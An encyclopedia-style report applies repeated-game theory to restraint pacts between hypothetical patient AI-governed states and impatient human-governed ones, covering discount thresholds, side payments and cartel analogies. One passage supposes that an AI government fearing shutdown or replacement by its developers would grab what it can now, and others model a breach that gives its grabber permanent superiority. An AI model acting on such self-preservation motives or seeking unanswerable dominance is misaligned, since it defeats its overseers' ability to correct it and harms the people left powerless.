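# Cooperation between patient AI-governed states and impatient human-governed states

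## Repeated games, discounting and the two kinds of state

Cooperation between patient AI-governed states and impatient human-governed states is a problem in both game theory and AI governance. The main questions are whether the two sides can sustain a pact of mutual restraint, and who has to give something up to keep it going. Under such a pact, each side holds back from gains it could seize now at the other's expense, such as by grabbing unclaimed resources or deploying a technology that nobody can later withdraw. The AI-governed states value a benefit next year almost as much as the same benefit today, while the human-governed states discount it much more heavily.

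No AI system governs a state today, so nobody has observed a pact between an AI-governed state and a human-governed one succeed or fail. The relevant research consists of laboratory experiments and theorems about repeated games, which economists developed largely with cartels, lenders and employers in mind. Applying either to an AI-governed state is extrapolation.

### Why anyone would want so long a pact

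The clearest example of a proposal that needs a very long pact is the long reflection, which the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have both argued for. They think that once humanity has made the risk of destroying itself very low, it should work out what is actually of value before doing anything irreversible on a cosmic scale. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Long reflection* collects the suggested lengths. Ord wrote of centuries or more, Hilary Greaves and colleagues of perhaps tens of thousands of years, Wei Dai of thousands or millions, and MacAskill of perhaps a million.

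These figures are loose. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 essay, Ord never intended an exact proposal, and freezing progress for a thousand years is not workable. The essay instead suggests letting AI systems do much of the thinking, since they might make more progress in a few years than humans would in a thousand. This would greatly shorten the wait but would still require a pact, because a polity could break ranks as easily in year two as in year two hundred.

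The economist Robin Hanson (2021) called the long reflection "a spectacularly bad idea" in *"Long reflection" is crazy bad idea*. The wiki entry credits him and Felix Stocker with the objection that reducing the risk would itself take large, irreversible decisions about space settlement, global governance and cognitive enhancement, which the reflection was supposed to postpone. If they are right, restraint would have to cover some irreversible choices and not others, and the polities would have to agree on which.

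The temptation to break an agreement could be enormous. *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from the research institute Forethought, gives the example of the solar system's resources, which nobody owns. The energy available might be a billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth, and a country or company that got there first could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority without military action. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists a related open question about how little intervention in other countries would be enough to keep the world stable. Part of the answer depends on how far a pact can be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it out of its own interest with no outside enforcer. Repeated games are a useful way to study this.

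### The restraint game

Call the AI-governed polity A and the human-governed polity H. Each year both choose, at the same moment, either to hold back or to grab. Four payoffs describe the results for either player: T for grabbing while the other holds back, R when both hold back, P when both grab, and S for holding back while the other grabs. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Take T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, with A's payoff first in each cell:

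| | H holds back | H grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A grabs** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If H holds back, A gets 5 by grabbing and 3 by holding back. If H grabs, A gets 1 by grabbing and 0 by holding back. So A grabs, H grabs by the same reasoning, and each gets 1 when both could have had 3. This is the outcome if the polities play only once and nobody can enforce a promise. Taking turns to grab would give each an average of 2.5, which is still less than the 3 each would get if both held back.

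### Repetition and the threshold of patience

Repetition changes this, because a polity that grabs this year may lose the other's restraint in every later year. How much that loss matters depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player puts on a payoff one period later relative to the same payoff now. With δ = 0.95, a hundred units next year count as 95 today. With δ = 0.2 they count as 20. To compare whole streams of payoffs, game theorists use the average discounted payoff, which Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, define for player i as

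(1 − δᵢ)(g₁ + δᵢg₂ + δᵢ²g₃ + …),

where g₁, g₂ and so on are the payoffs in successive periods. The factor in front rescales the sum, so that 3 every year for ever is worth exactly 3. The little subscript on δ matters here. It gives each player a discount factor of its own, where simpler treatments hand everybody the same one.

The plainest strategy that punishes a breach is the grim trigger: hold back as long as nobody has ever grabbed, and after a single grab by anyone, grab in every year from then on. Suppose both polities follow it and one of them considers a breach. Keeping the pact yields R every year, an average of R. A breach yields T once and P for ever after, an average of (1 − δ)T + δP. The pact is worth keeping if

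R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP.

Economists call a condition of this kind an incentive constraint. Rearranging it gives δ(T − P) ≥ T − R, and so

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A state that breaches gains 2 units this year and loses 2 units in each later year, and at δ = 0.5 the discounted later losses total exactly 2. The threat is also credible, because once both sides grab every year, neither gains by holding back alone.

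The inequality has no term for how long the pact should last, so even a million-year agreement doesn't require either polity to care about the year 3000. At δ = 0.95, a payoff a century away carries a weight of about 0.6%. The pact survives indefinitely as long as, every year, each polity values the next stretch of cooperation more than what it could gain by defecting that year.

Grim trigger is one of many possible arrangements. The folk theorem, which Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin gave in its standard version in 1986, shows that under mild conditions, patient enough players can sustain many different outcomes in equilibrium. These include any division of payoffs that the game can produce and that leaves each player better off than the worst the others could force on it. Lasting restraint is therefore possible, but so are endless grabbing and lopsided deals in which one side holds back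 far more than the other. The theorem doesn't predict which of these the two states would reach.

The threshold calculation also assumes that each polity sees what the other did. Cavounidis and colleagues analyse a prisoner's dilemma in which the players see only a noisy public signal. The good signal appears with probability 0.9 if both cooperate, 0.8 if one defects and 0.1 if both do. A bad signal doesn't show who was at fault, so the punishment falls on both. Because bad signals sometimes appear even when both cooperate, the players fall short of full cooperation however patient they are. This is a serious limitation for a pact about secret programmes.

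A final year known in advance would also undermine cooperation. In that year neither state has future cooperation to lose, so both grab. Expecting this, they have no reason to hold back the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. A long reflection with a fixed closing date would face this problem unless the polities had some other way to enforce cooperation. An open or uncertain end avoids it. The example also assumes that the victim can hit back. If a grab brought the permanent superiority that worries Forethought, the grabber would never have to live with P.

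In the running example, each period is one year. The discount factor δ_A = 0.95 is well above the threshold of 0.5, and δ_H = 0.2 is well below it. These values are illustrative.

### Why a human polity might be impatient

A state's decision-makers usually hold office for a short time. A minister who expects to be gone in three years gains from defecting now and leaves the lost cooperation to a successor, so the state may act on the minister's discount factor even when its citizens are more patient. This short-sightedness, which some writers call *policy myopia*, can also come from below. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that emotionally intense, short-horizon issues look more urgent to institutions than slow structural ones, whatever their real effect on welfare. Present bias, the extra weight people give to whatever is immediate,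 also leads them to abandon plans they made sincerely.

The risk of extinction can itself make people impatient. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models a person who has no time preference but might die. If the yearly risk of individual death is m and the yearly risk of human extinction is M, this person weights utility t years ahead by (1 − m)ᵗ(1 − M)ᵗ. If the person cares equally about descendants and births exactly replace deaths, m drops out because the children will be there to enjoy what the parent misses, but M stays because extinction kills the children too. In this model, people who come to believe that extinction is likelier therefore become more impatient and have less reason to pay for preventing it. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that people may dismiss a risk that has never materialised, in which case their discounting does not change.

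On its own, the effect is modest. Even a very pessimistic belief in a 5% annual chance of extinction would lower the discount factor only to 0.95, the figure for A. The long reflection is also supposed to begin after the risk has fallen, so fear of extinction would do its harm earlier, while humans are trying to negotiate a pact.

Measured human impatience is greater than that, though δ is nowhere near 0.2. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments that found a mean annual discount rate of about 0.33, or a δ of roughly 0.75, with very large uncertainty. Macroeconomic models typically use a rate of about 0.05, or a δ of 0.95, which makes human economies in aggregate look as patient as A. Both values of δ are above the threshold, so with these payoffs and a one-year period, an average human would keep the pact.

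δ_H falls to 0.2 only when the human government is in a bad position. A leader with a δ of 0.75 who cares only about what happens while he is in office, and has a 27% chance of still being there next year, has an effective discount factor of about 0.2. Slow detection has a similar effect. If a breach goes unnoticed for five years, the breaker receives T in each of those years before the punishment starts, and the number to compare with the threshold is 0.75 to the fifth power, or about 0.24. Even a three-year delay, which gives 0.42, would be enough to make the pact fail. So δ_H = 0.2 is an extreme case, and an H with secure leaders and good inspectors could do much better.

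### Why an AI polity might be patient, and the grounds for doubt

An AI system does not age and can run from a backup, and an AI government need not face elections. In the model above, m is therefore close to zero for such a system, leaving only the risk of catastrophes that would destroy every copy. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, also makes the restraint of an overwhelmingly strong AI depend on its patience.

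This inference is shaky, however. An AI government has no natural lifespan, but it may still doubt that it will survive the year. If it expects a rival to shut it down, or its developers to replace it with a successor that has other goals, it has good reason to take what it can now. Its goals might also have deadlines. And its time preference comes from training, so someone with access could presumably change it.

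Measurements of current language models partly support the assumption. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) asked 16 models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. They asked each question 20 times and reversed the order of the options in half the runs. The choices implied annual interest rates from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or discount factors from roughly 0.96 down to 0.9, and nearly all the models were reasonably consistent. The running example's discount factor of 0.95 is within that range. But the models were choosing for somebody else, and sensible financial advice may imply rates close to market interest rates however patient the adviser is. Fish and colleagues leave open how far the rates apply in other contexts.

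*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which language models also discounted three to eight times less steeply than human controls. This patience was easy to shift. Step-by-step reasoning made a model with 4 billion parameters more present-biased and one with 8 billion more patient. Adding a vector to the smaller model's internal activations could raise its odds of favouring the long-term option about 3.4 times, and could also lower them.

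Prompting is a less reliable way to change a model's patience. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) prompted 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented, and only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini adjusted their choices as expected. GPT-4o discounted the future more when told to be future-oriented. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini also chose patiently when told to act as an AI. This may hint that AI-governed states would be patient, but it may only reflect a learned view of how an AI should answer.

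A single discount factor δ is also a problem. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that as models grow, a hyperbolic curve fits their discounting better and an exponential one fits it worse. Humans also tend to discount hyperbolically. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues interpret the hyperbolic fit as a sign that large models give considerable weight to the long run. But a hyperbolic discounter discounts steeply over the near term and only gradually over decades, so no constant δ describes it, and its plans can change as a temptation gets closer.

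All of these tests concern modest sums of money, and none involves a system that governs anything. This report therefore assumes throughout that AI polities are patient, and results that rely on δ_A = 0.95 apply only to AI polities that are that patient.

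## Why the impatient side is the weak link

Each polity's incentive constraint depends on its own discount factor. A would average 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 a year by breaking the pact, far less than the 3 it gets by holding back. H would average 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2, so H breaks it. Raising A's discount factor to 0.99 or 0.9999 would make no difference, because H's average doesn't depend on it. A also can't threaten H with anything worse within the game, because H can always secure at least 1 a year by grabbing.

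So A has 1.8 a year to spare and H is 1.2 short. Side payments would let A cover H's shortfall, since their discount factors average 0.575, above the threshold of 0.5. Without payments, full mutual restraint is impossible at δ_H = 0.2.

### Partial restraint

Partial restraint may survive even if full restraint does not. In *On the Size and Structure of Group Cooperation*, Haag and Lagunoff (2003) analyse a prisoner's dilemma in which each player cooperates with a probability between 0 and 1 that stays the same in every period, and any departure leads to permanent defection. They prefer to interpret this probability as an observable level of effort. In a pact over resources, it could be the share of a deposit that a state leaves alone.

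With the payoffs of the restraint game, their formulas cap H's restraint at δ_H/0.5, or 40%. If δ_A is at least 0.875, A holds back completely while H holds back 40% of the time. If δ_A is between about 0.31 and 0.875, both hold back only partly, and below 0.31 neither holds back at all. A's patience therefore affects the outcome, but even a perfectly patient A can't get H above 40%. At that ceiling, A averages only 1.2 a year, compared with 1 from open grabbing, while H averages 4.2.

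Haag and Lagunoff also prove that moving discount factors further apart around the same average lowers average cooperation. Two polities with discount factors of 0.575 would both cooperate fully. If their discount factors were instead 0.95 and 0.2, which have the same average, their cooperation would average at most 70%.

### One impatient member among many

Adding patient members to the pact doesn't change H's choice. Suppose H shares a resource with nine polities as patient as A, and each polity's payoff is its average from playing the restraint game against the other nine. Each must either hold back towards all the others or grab from all of them. H still compares 3 for holding back with 4.2 for grabbing, so it still grabs.

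The other nine could keep cooperating without H. Each would get 3 from eight partners and 0 from H, an average of about 2.7, while a breach that ended the pact would be worth only about 1.2. They would therefore tolerate H, which would collect 5 every year without being punished. In a pact of three, the two patient members would get 1.5 each and would need discount factors of at least 0.75 to tolerate H. All this assumes that one member's breaches do limited damage. If they are enough to ruin the resource, H's impatience ends the pact for everybody.

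The members might prefer to expel H. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) models groups that expel defectors. Expulsion also hurts the remaining members when they would rather not shrink the group, which makes the threat less credible, but the paper shows that it can still promote cooperation. If H gets 1 a year outside the pact, though, the sum is still 4.2, so expulsion would protect the others from H without deterring it.

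A treaty that needs unanimous consent gives H even more influence. Berglöf, Burkart and colleagues, in *Club-in-the-Club*, study organisations whose members differ in productivity and find that under unanimity the least efficient member sets everyone's effort at the level she prefers. The others can respond by threatening to form an inner club. This is only an analogy, since productivity isn't patience, but the patient polities would have a similar reason to want a smaller pact among themselves.

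### Governments that do not last

The most impatient possible player lives for one period and so has a discount factor of 0. In *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990) study long-lived players who face a succession of such opponents, each of whom plays once but knows everything that happened before. In a simultaneous-move prisoner's dilemma, every short-lived player cheats because it will be gone before any punishment arrives, so the long-lived player has no reason to cooperate either. More generally, short-lived players do whatever is best for them in the current period, and Fudenberg and colleagues prove that this limits the long-lived players' payoffs however patient they are.

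Cooperation becomes possible if the short-lived player moves first and the long-lived player responds immediately. Suppose each H government lasts a year and moves first, and A replies within the same year. A government that grabs gets 1 because A grabs back, while one that holds back gets 3, so it holds back even if it doesn't care about the future. A could then get 5 by grabbing, but at δ_A = 0.95 it does better by keeping the trust of later governments. If H moves second, cooperation fails again.

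Patience doesn't remove every loss for the long-lived player. In some games, it can get short-lived opponents to cooperate only by randomising between actions. If they see which action it took but not the probabilities it used, it must be indifferent between those actions, so the ones that are better for it now must lead to a worse future. Fudenberg and colleagues show that this loss remains as the discount factor approaches 1. A might face the same loss if it inspected H at random.

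Real governments usually last longer than a year, but everyone knows in advance when a four-year term will end, and the next government bears A's response to a grab made in the final year. If the outgoing government cares only about its own time in office, it has no reason to show restraint in that year. Both sides can foresee this, so restraint also fails in the year before, and so on back to the start of the term, as it would in a pact with a fixed closing date.

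Economists study this problem with overlapping generations of players, who have finite lives and join and leave at different times. *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (Kandori 1992) shows that such players can approximately sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if their lives and overlaps are long enough. *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (Cremer 1986) argues that people with finite lives cooperate more when they belong to an organisation that lasts for ever, and that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks. Postponing rewards also deals with the problem of the last year. In the proof in *A New Folk Theorem in OLG Games* (Morooka 2022), a player about to retire receives a "terminal bonus", the game's best payoff, for its last few periods, but loses the bonus if it cheats beforehand.

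In the restraint game, A could do something similar by holding back alone in the last year of each four-year term. The government would get 5 that year if it had held back until then, and 1 if it had cheated. This is enough to make a government hold back for its first three years if its yearly discount factor is at least 0.5, so it would work with the 0.75 measured in experiments on people but not with 0.2. A would get nothing every fourth year and still average a little over 2. But a treaty that lets one side cheat before each election would be odd, and the arrangement requires everyone to know in advance which year is the government's last, which rules out leaders who might fall at any time.

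The theorems are about patient players. *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games* (Kim and Morooka, 2024) explains that Kandori's result fixes long lives first and then requires discount factors close to 1, while Morooka's fixes the discount factor first and then requires a life long enough for it. An H government with δ = 0.2 and a short term meets neither condition.

It would help more if leaders cared about what happens under their successors. *A “Super” Folk Theorem for Dynastic Repeated Games* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2006) studies players who each live for a limited time but have the preferences of someone who lives forever. Few governments care that much about the next one, but they may not need to. The leader with a discount factor of 0.75 and a 27% chance of staying in office each year gains 2 this year by grabbing and loses 2 in every later year, so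 he keeps the pact if all the later years together count for at least as much as this one. The later years he expects to be in office count for about 0.25 times as much as this year, and those under his successors would count for 2.75 times as much if he cared about them fully. He needs only 0.75 from his successors' years, so he will keep the pact if he cares roughly 27% as much about the country under them as under himself.

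### Present bias

A government that lasts one year and gives all later years a reduced weight has β–δ preferences. It weights this year at 1, next year at βδ, the year after at βδ², and so on. The same formula, with β below 1, is the standard model of present bias in individuals.

Chade, Prokopovych and Smith (2008), in *Repeated games with present-biased preferences*, work out what this does to repeated games. A player with these preferences values a constant stream of payoffs as an ordinary discounter would with the effective discount factor

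βδ / (1 − δ + βδ).

The pact holds if this effective factor is at least 0.5. With δ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, the factor is 0.6, so the pact holds. At the same δ, it fails only if β is below a third. For the factor to fall to 0.2, β would have to be about 0.08. Present bias alone is therefore unlikely to explain an H as impatient as the one in the running example. Short tenure or slow detection is a better explanation.

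Present bias can make a government break a pact it sincerely meant to keep. Suppose β is 0.25. If the government is asked today whether it will hold back next year, it says yes, because β reduces the weight of next year and all later years by the same factor. When next year arrives, β no longer applies to it but still applies to the later years. The effective discount factor is then 0.43, and the government breaks the pact. Testing the pact only by what the parties promise in advance would miss this problem.

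The remedy is to make holding back worthwhile at the moment of choice, as calculated with the effective factor. Chade and colleagues prove that present-biased players can sustain any equilibrium outcome by threatening whoever cheats with that player's worst equilibrium. Under this arrangement no player even plans to cheat later, so the players' present and future selves need not disagree.

They also find that more patience need not enlarge the set of equilibrium payoffs, which it always does under ordinary discounting, at least if the players can coordinate on a public random signal. In one of their examples, with δ at 0.7 and β at 11/21, a player's equilibrium payoffs range from 0.1 to 1. Raising β to 12/21 raises the minimum to about 0.104 and leaves the maximum unchanged. A payoff as low as 0.1 requires the player to accept a loss today in return for good treatment later. If it refuses,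 it gets a mediocre future, and a player with a higher β gives that future more weight and so refuses more readily.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the worst punishment is just the outcome of playing once, so raising β or δ never removes an equilibrium payoff. A more patient H is therefore never harder to deal with in the restraint game. More patience could remove some equilibrium payoffs under a pact that made offenders pay reparations before readmitting them, because they would have to agree to their own punishment. In a related result, Obara and Park (2015) show in *Repeated Games with General Discounting* that the worst credible punishment for a certain class of present-biased players is milder than the minmax payoff, the lowest level to which the others could hold a player. Both papers assume that all players discount in the same way, so applying their results to A and H together is an extrapolation.

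### How quickly the other side must respond

Just as slow detection lowers a polity's effective discount factor, a quick response raises it. If a polity discounts continuously at a rate r and the answer comes after a time Δ, its discount factor for the game is δ = e^(−rΔ). The pact holds when this is at least 0.5, so

Δ ≤ ln 2 / r.

H's yearly factor of 0.2 means r = 1.61, and A's 0.95 means r = 0.051. The value of a future payoff therefore halves in about 5 months for H and 13.5 years for A. A must detect and answer H's cheating within those 5 months, while H has 13.5 years to answer A's. If A responds in three months, H's factor over that delay is 0.2 to the power of a quarter, or about 0.67. Breaking the pact is then worth 0.33 × 5 + 0.67 × 1 = 2.3 to H, less than the 3 from keeping it, so the pact holds without any payment.

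A bigger temptation, T, shortens both windows. The table varies T while holding R at 3 and P at 1. It assumes that the victim's loss grows with T, so that taking turns to grab stays worse than mutual restraint.

| Payoff from grabbing alone (T) | Patience threshold | Time to answer H | Time to answer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.2 | 1 year | 31 years |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 months | 13.5 years |
| 9 | 0.75 | 2 months | 5.6 years |
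| 41 | 0.95 | 12 days | 1 year |

The delay runs from the start of the breach until the response hurts, so it includes the time needed to notice the breach, work out who did it, decide on a response and carry it out. Annual inspections would be more than enough to deter A but too slow to deter H. H would therefore have to accept much more intrusive monitoring than it needed to impose on A, and its public may well resent this.

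The formula also assumes that H's discount rate is constant over time. That is reasonable for a leader who could fall on any day, but a government a month before an election it expects to lose has a horizon of a month, so a three-month response would come too late. The formula doesn't suit β–δ preferences either. Obara and Park point out that β would presumably change if the periods became shorter, and that a bias that vanishes after one period is hard to defend when the period is very short. Without exponential discounting, the window in the running example ends at the date that divides the total weight H puts on the future in half. If H discounts steeply over the next few weeks and gently afterwards, that date could be well over five months away.

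Harsher sanctions are a poor substitute for faster ones. Suppose A could impose sanctions that pushed H below the 1 a year it gets from mutual grabbing. If they began a year after the breach, they would have to hold H at −5 a year for ever to deter it. If they began after two years, they would have to hold it at −45, and after five years at about −6,000. Each year of delay cuts a threat's deterrent effect on H by four fifths, and no plausible sanction could grow fast enough to make up for that.

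If punishment starts within three months, by contrast, it can be mild. H gains 2 at a yearly rate during the quarter in which it cheats, and loses 2 at the same rate in each quarter of punishment. H weights the next two quarters at 0.67 and 0.45, which add up to more than 1, so six months of mutual grabbing followed by a return to the pact is enough to deter it. Where monitoring is noisy, as in the example from Cavounidis and colleagues, quick responses probably lead to more false alarms because they leave less time to check. But a false alarm that triggers six months of punishment does much less damage than one that ends the pact.

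None of this helps if a single breach is decisive. Suppose there is a probability q that a grab gives the grabber permanent superiority, so that it goes on receiving 5 every year and nobody can answer. With probability 1 − q, the other side responds as before. The condition for keeping the pact becomes

δ(1 − q) ≥ 0.5.

If the other side responds to a breach within three months, H keeps the pact only if q is below about 25%. A, with a discount factor of 0.95, keeps it up to about 47% even if the response takes a year. If q is 50% or more, no state would keep the pact, however patient it is and however quickly the other side can respond. These limits are too high if, as is likely, permanent superiority is worth far more than 5 a year. Monitoring could still help against such a breach, but only if it caught the preparations while the other side could still stop them.

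## How unequal shares can hold the pact together

H breaks the pact because it is 1.2 a year short, while A has 1.8 a year to spare. Most of the theory about how a patient party can cover an impatient one's shortfall concerns price-fixing cartels. Cartels are a reasonable comparison because no court will enforce their illegal agreements, so every member has to find the agreement worth keeping, and because their members also differ in patience. Obara and Zincenko (2017) point out in *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms* that some firms pay more for capital than others, and that managers tend to favour the short run when their pay follows the current share price.

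### Dividing a market

The firms in Obara and Zincenko's model sell the same product at the same constant cost. Whoever charges the lowest price serves the whole market, and firms that tie for the lowest price can divide the market however they like. Suppose a cartel of n firms charges the monopoly price, and let the total profit be 1 a year. Firm i earns its share, sᵢ, every year. If it undercuts the others by a penny, it takes almost the whole 1 this year and nothing afterwards, because the price war that follows wipes out everyone's profit. Undercutting is therefore worth an average of 1 − δᵢ, and the firm stays loyal only if

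sᵢ ≥ 1 − δᵢ.

Andersson (2006), in *Bargaining in Collusive Markets*, derives this bound for two firms. A firm as patient as A needs at least 5% of the market to keep colluding, and one as impatient as H needs at least 80%.

The shares add up to 1, so the minimum shares can't exceed 1 in total. For n firms, the minimum shares add up to n minus the sum of the discount factors, so the average discount factor must be at least (n − 1)/n. That is a half for two firms, two thirds for three and 0.9 for ten. The economist Joseph Harrington proved this in 1989 for cartels with constant prices and shares. Obara and Zincenko show that varying prices and shares over time doesn't help. If the average discount factor is below the threshold, every equilibrium has the competitive price in every period.

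Unequal patience therefore does not in itself prevent cooperation if the shares can also be unequal. If A and H had to split the market equally, each would need a discount factor of at least 0.5, and H would undercut A however patient A was. If they can choose the split, their average discount factor of 0.575 is high enough to sustain the pact, with H taking between 80% and 95% of the market.

Obara and Zincenko also find that the most and least patient firms usually end up with most of the market. Take three firms with discount factors of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3, which need at least 5%, 10% and 70% of the market. The least patient firm gets a large share because it is easily tempted to cheat. The most patient firm gets its 5% plus the 15% left over, because distant profits are worth the most to it. The middle firm gets only its 10%.

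The result changes if each firm can serve only part of the market. The cartel's members must then be more patient on average to sustain a higher price, so firms that can't sustain the monopoly price may still sustain a lower one. By analogy, if a state could seize only a limited amount each year, a modest pact might survive where a stricter one would fail.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how AI systems cooperate when they differ in patience. Agents built on the language model DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly set prices in a simulated market, and each agent's prompt gave it a time horizon over which to maximise profit. Two patient agents ended up charging about 22% above the competitive price, a patient and a short-sighted agent about 10% above it, and two short-sighted agents roughly the competitive price. Unequal patience therefore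 weakened cooperation without destroying it, much like the partial restraint in Haag and Lagunoff's model. But the agents' patience came from a line in a prompt, and they had no way to compensate one another.

### A patient leader

*Leader-Driven Collusion* (Ortner, 2026) studies a cartel with one patient leader and several less patient followers who share a discount factor δ. If prices are constant, the leader does best by giving each follower 1 − δ of the market and keeping the rest. With A as the leader and H as the only follower, H gets 80% and A gets 20%.

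Real cartels have done something like this. In the beta carotene, vitamin B2 and biotin cartels, the largest producers promised smaller ones a growing market share to get them to join and keep them from defecting. Ortner also discusses US Steel, whose market share fell from around 50% to around 41% while the American government was accusing it of monopolising the industry. The company's defenders took this as proof of competition, and the government lost. In Ortner's model, the leader's share would also fall if it were ceding sales to rivals to keep them colluding, so the decline is only weak evidence that US Steel was doing this.

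With two or more followers, the leader does better still by starting with a low price and raising it. If the leader's discount factor is 0.95 and two followers have 0.6 each, the price starts at 36% of the monopoly level, rises to 60% the next year and then stays at 100%. The leader makes all the sales in the first two years, and after that each follower gets 40% of sales. The followers wait because undercutting a low price gains them little and would lose them their future share. An AI-governed polity facing several human-governed ones might begin with a pact over small stakes, keep most of the early benefit and widen the pact later, if the others trusted it to share then.

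The split can also favour H, and by a much wider margin. In the equilibrium that is best for H, Ortner's formula gives H the whole market for about 27 years, after which A collects 20% for ever. A accepts this because, at its yearly discount factor of 0.95, 20% of the market for ever is worth four years of the whole market when its share begins. Discounted back over the 27 years, that is worth one year of the whole market, which is what A could get by undercutting today.

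### Paying for restraint

The same reasoning can be carried over to the restraint game. What follows is an adaptation made for this purpose, not a published theorem. It assumes that each side sees what the other did and that A can transfer payoffs to H without loss. Suppose A makes a conditional payment, w, at the end of every year in which it has seen H hold back. If either side grabs, or A fails to pay, both grab in every year from then on. H keeps the pact if

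R + w ≥ (1 − δ_H)T + δ_H P,

and A keeps it if

R − w ≥ (1 − δ_A)T + δ_A P.

Adding the two makes w disappear, and rearranging gives

(δ_A + δ_H)/2 ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Without payments, each polity had to meet this threshold separately, but with payments only their average discount factor has to meet it. The cartel condition is a special case in which an undercutting firm gets T = 1, an equal split gives R = 1/n and a price war gives P = 0, so the threshold becomes (n − 1)/n.

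In the running example, H will cooperate only if the payment w is at least 1.2, and A only if it is at most 1.8. H therefore gets at least 4.2 of the 6 that the two produce each year, and A gets at most 1.8. A still prefers this to the 1 a year it would get if both grabbed. A could also hold back all year and then refuse to pay, but this would average only 1.1, so it is less tempting than an outright grab. Bargaining determines where the payment falls between 1.2 and 1.8. A also has to pay after H has held back, since H could otherwise take the payment and grab anyway.

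With these payoffs, H will accept no less than 2 − 4δ_H, and A will pay no more than 4δ_A − 2. The table shows how the smallest workable payment changes with H's patience when δ_A is 0.95.

| H's discount factor | Smallest payment | H's yearly total | A's yearly total | Does A keep the pact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 2.6 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 1.8 | Yes |
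| 0.05 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 | Just |
| 0.02 | 1.92 | 4.92 | 1.08 | No |

At δ_H = 0.02, no payment satisfies both sides. A's patience now matters, which it didn't when H had to be persuaded without payments. If δ_A were 0.98 instead of 0.95, A would be willing to pay the 1.92 H needs, and the pact would just hold.

The analysis depends heavily on the assumption that payments pass from A to H without loss. If the payments are worth less to H than what A gives up to make them, the pact in the running example holds only if no more than a third of the value is lost. But an AI-governed polity might make medicines or software that are worth far more to humans than they cost to produce. At δ_H = 0.02, the pact would work if each unit that A gave up were worth just 7% more to H.

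The payment may also need to vary from year to year. Ortner extends the cartel model to a market where demand fluctuates, and finds that the impatient firms need a larger share in a boom, when there is more to gain by undercutting. The same holds for states. Suppose T is 4 in half of all years and 6 in the rest, and both sides learn which before they choose. A fixed payment of 1.2 would fail in the years when T is 6. A could instead pay 0.2 when T is 4 and 2.2 when T is 6, which also averages 1.2 and keeps H loyal every year. This would be hard to do under a treaty that sets payments decades ahead.

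Adding patient members to the pact can make it easier or harder to compensate H, depending on whether the gain from a breach grows with the number of members. In the restraint game with nine polities as patient as A, each can give H about 0.13 a year at little loss to itself. In a cartel of ten, the same discount factors average 0.875, which is below the required 0.9, so the cartel fails. A firm that undercuts the cartel takes every member's business, so the temptation grows with the size of the group. A polity that grabs in the restraint game gains 2 however many members there are. A race for a single prize, such as control of the solar system's resources, looks more like the cartel.

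Larger payments can also partly make up for slower monitoring. A must pay at least 1.2 if it needs a year to respond to a grab, but only about 0.2 if it can respond within six months.

### Tolerating some breaches

If A can't pay H, it could tolerate an occasional defection by H. Balanquit (2011), in *Equilibrium Restoration in a Class of Tolerant Strategies*, works through an example with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, where ordinary cooperation requires a discount factor of at least a third. The patient player always cooperates, while the impatient one alternates between defecting and cooperating, starting with defection. Any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection. The impatient player will keep to the pattern with a discount factor as low as 0.26, but the patient player now needs one of about 0.77.

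Balanquit proves that if ordinary cooperation needs a discount factor of at least d, no pattern that alternates tolerated breaches with cooperation can work at a discount factor below d/(1 + d). In the restraint game d is 0.5, so the limit is 1/3, and H's discount factor of 0.2 is too low.

H gives up 2 whenever it holds back. The best reward that tolerance can offer is to let H grab alone in every later year, which gives it 5 instead of 1. At δ_H = 0.2, an extra 4 in every later year is worth only 1 today, which is too little to make up for the 2 H gives up now. The reward therefore has to arrive in the same year as the temptation.

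A wouldn't tolerate many breaches. It gets 0 in a year when it lets H grab and 3 in a year when both hold back. If it allowed two breaches for each year of restraint, it would average about 1 a year, no better than open grabbing. If it allows a breach every other year, H's discount factor must be at least 0.37 for the pact to hold.

Tolerance works if H is only slightly too impatient. By Balanquit's formula, A can get two years of restraint for every breach when δ_H is 0.45, and four when it is 0.49. But tolerance is wasteful, because A loses 3 from each breach and H gains only 2. At 0.45, A would average about 2 a year by tolerating breaches and 2.8 by paying H the 0.2 it needs.

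A also cannot expect permanent restraint in return for tolerating a run of breaches. Balanquit proves that this arrangement fails, because when the tolerated years end, the impatient player faces the same choice that made it defect before.

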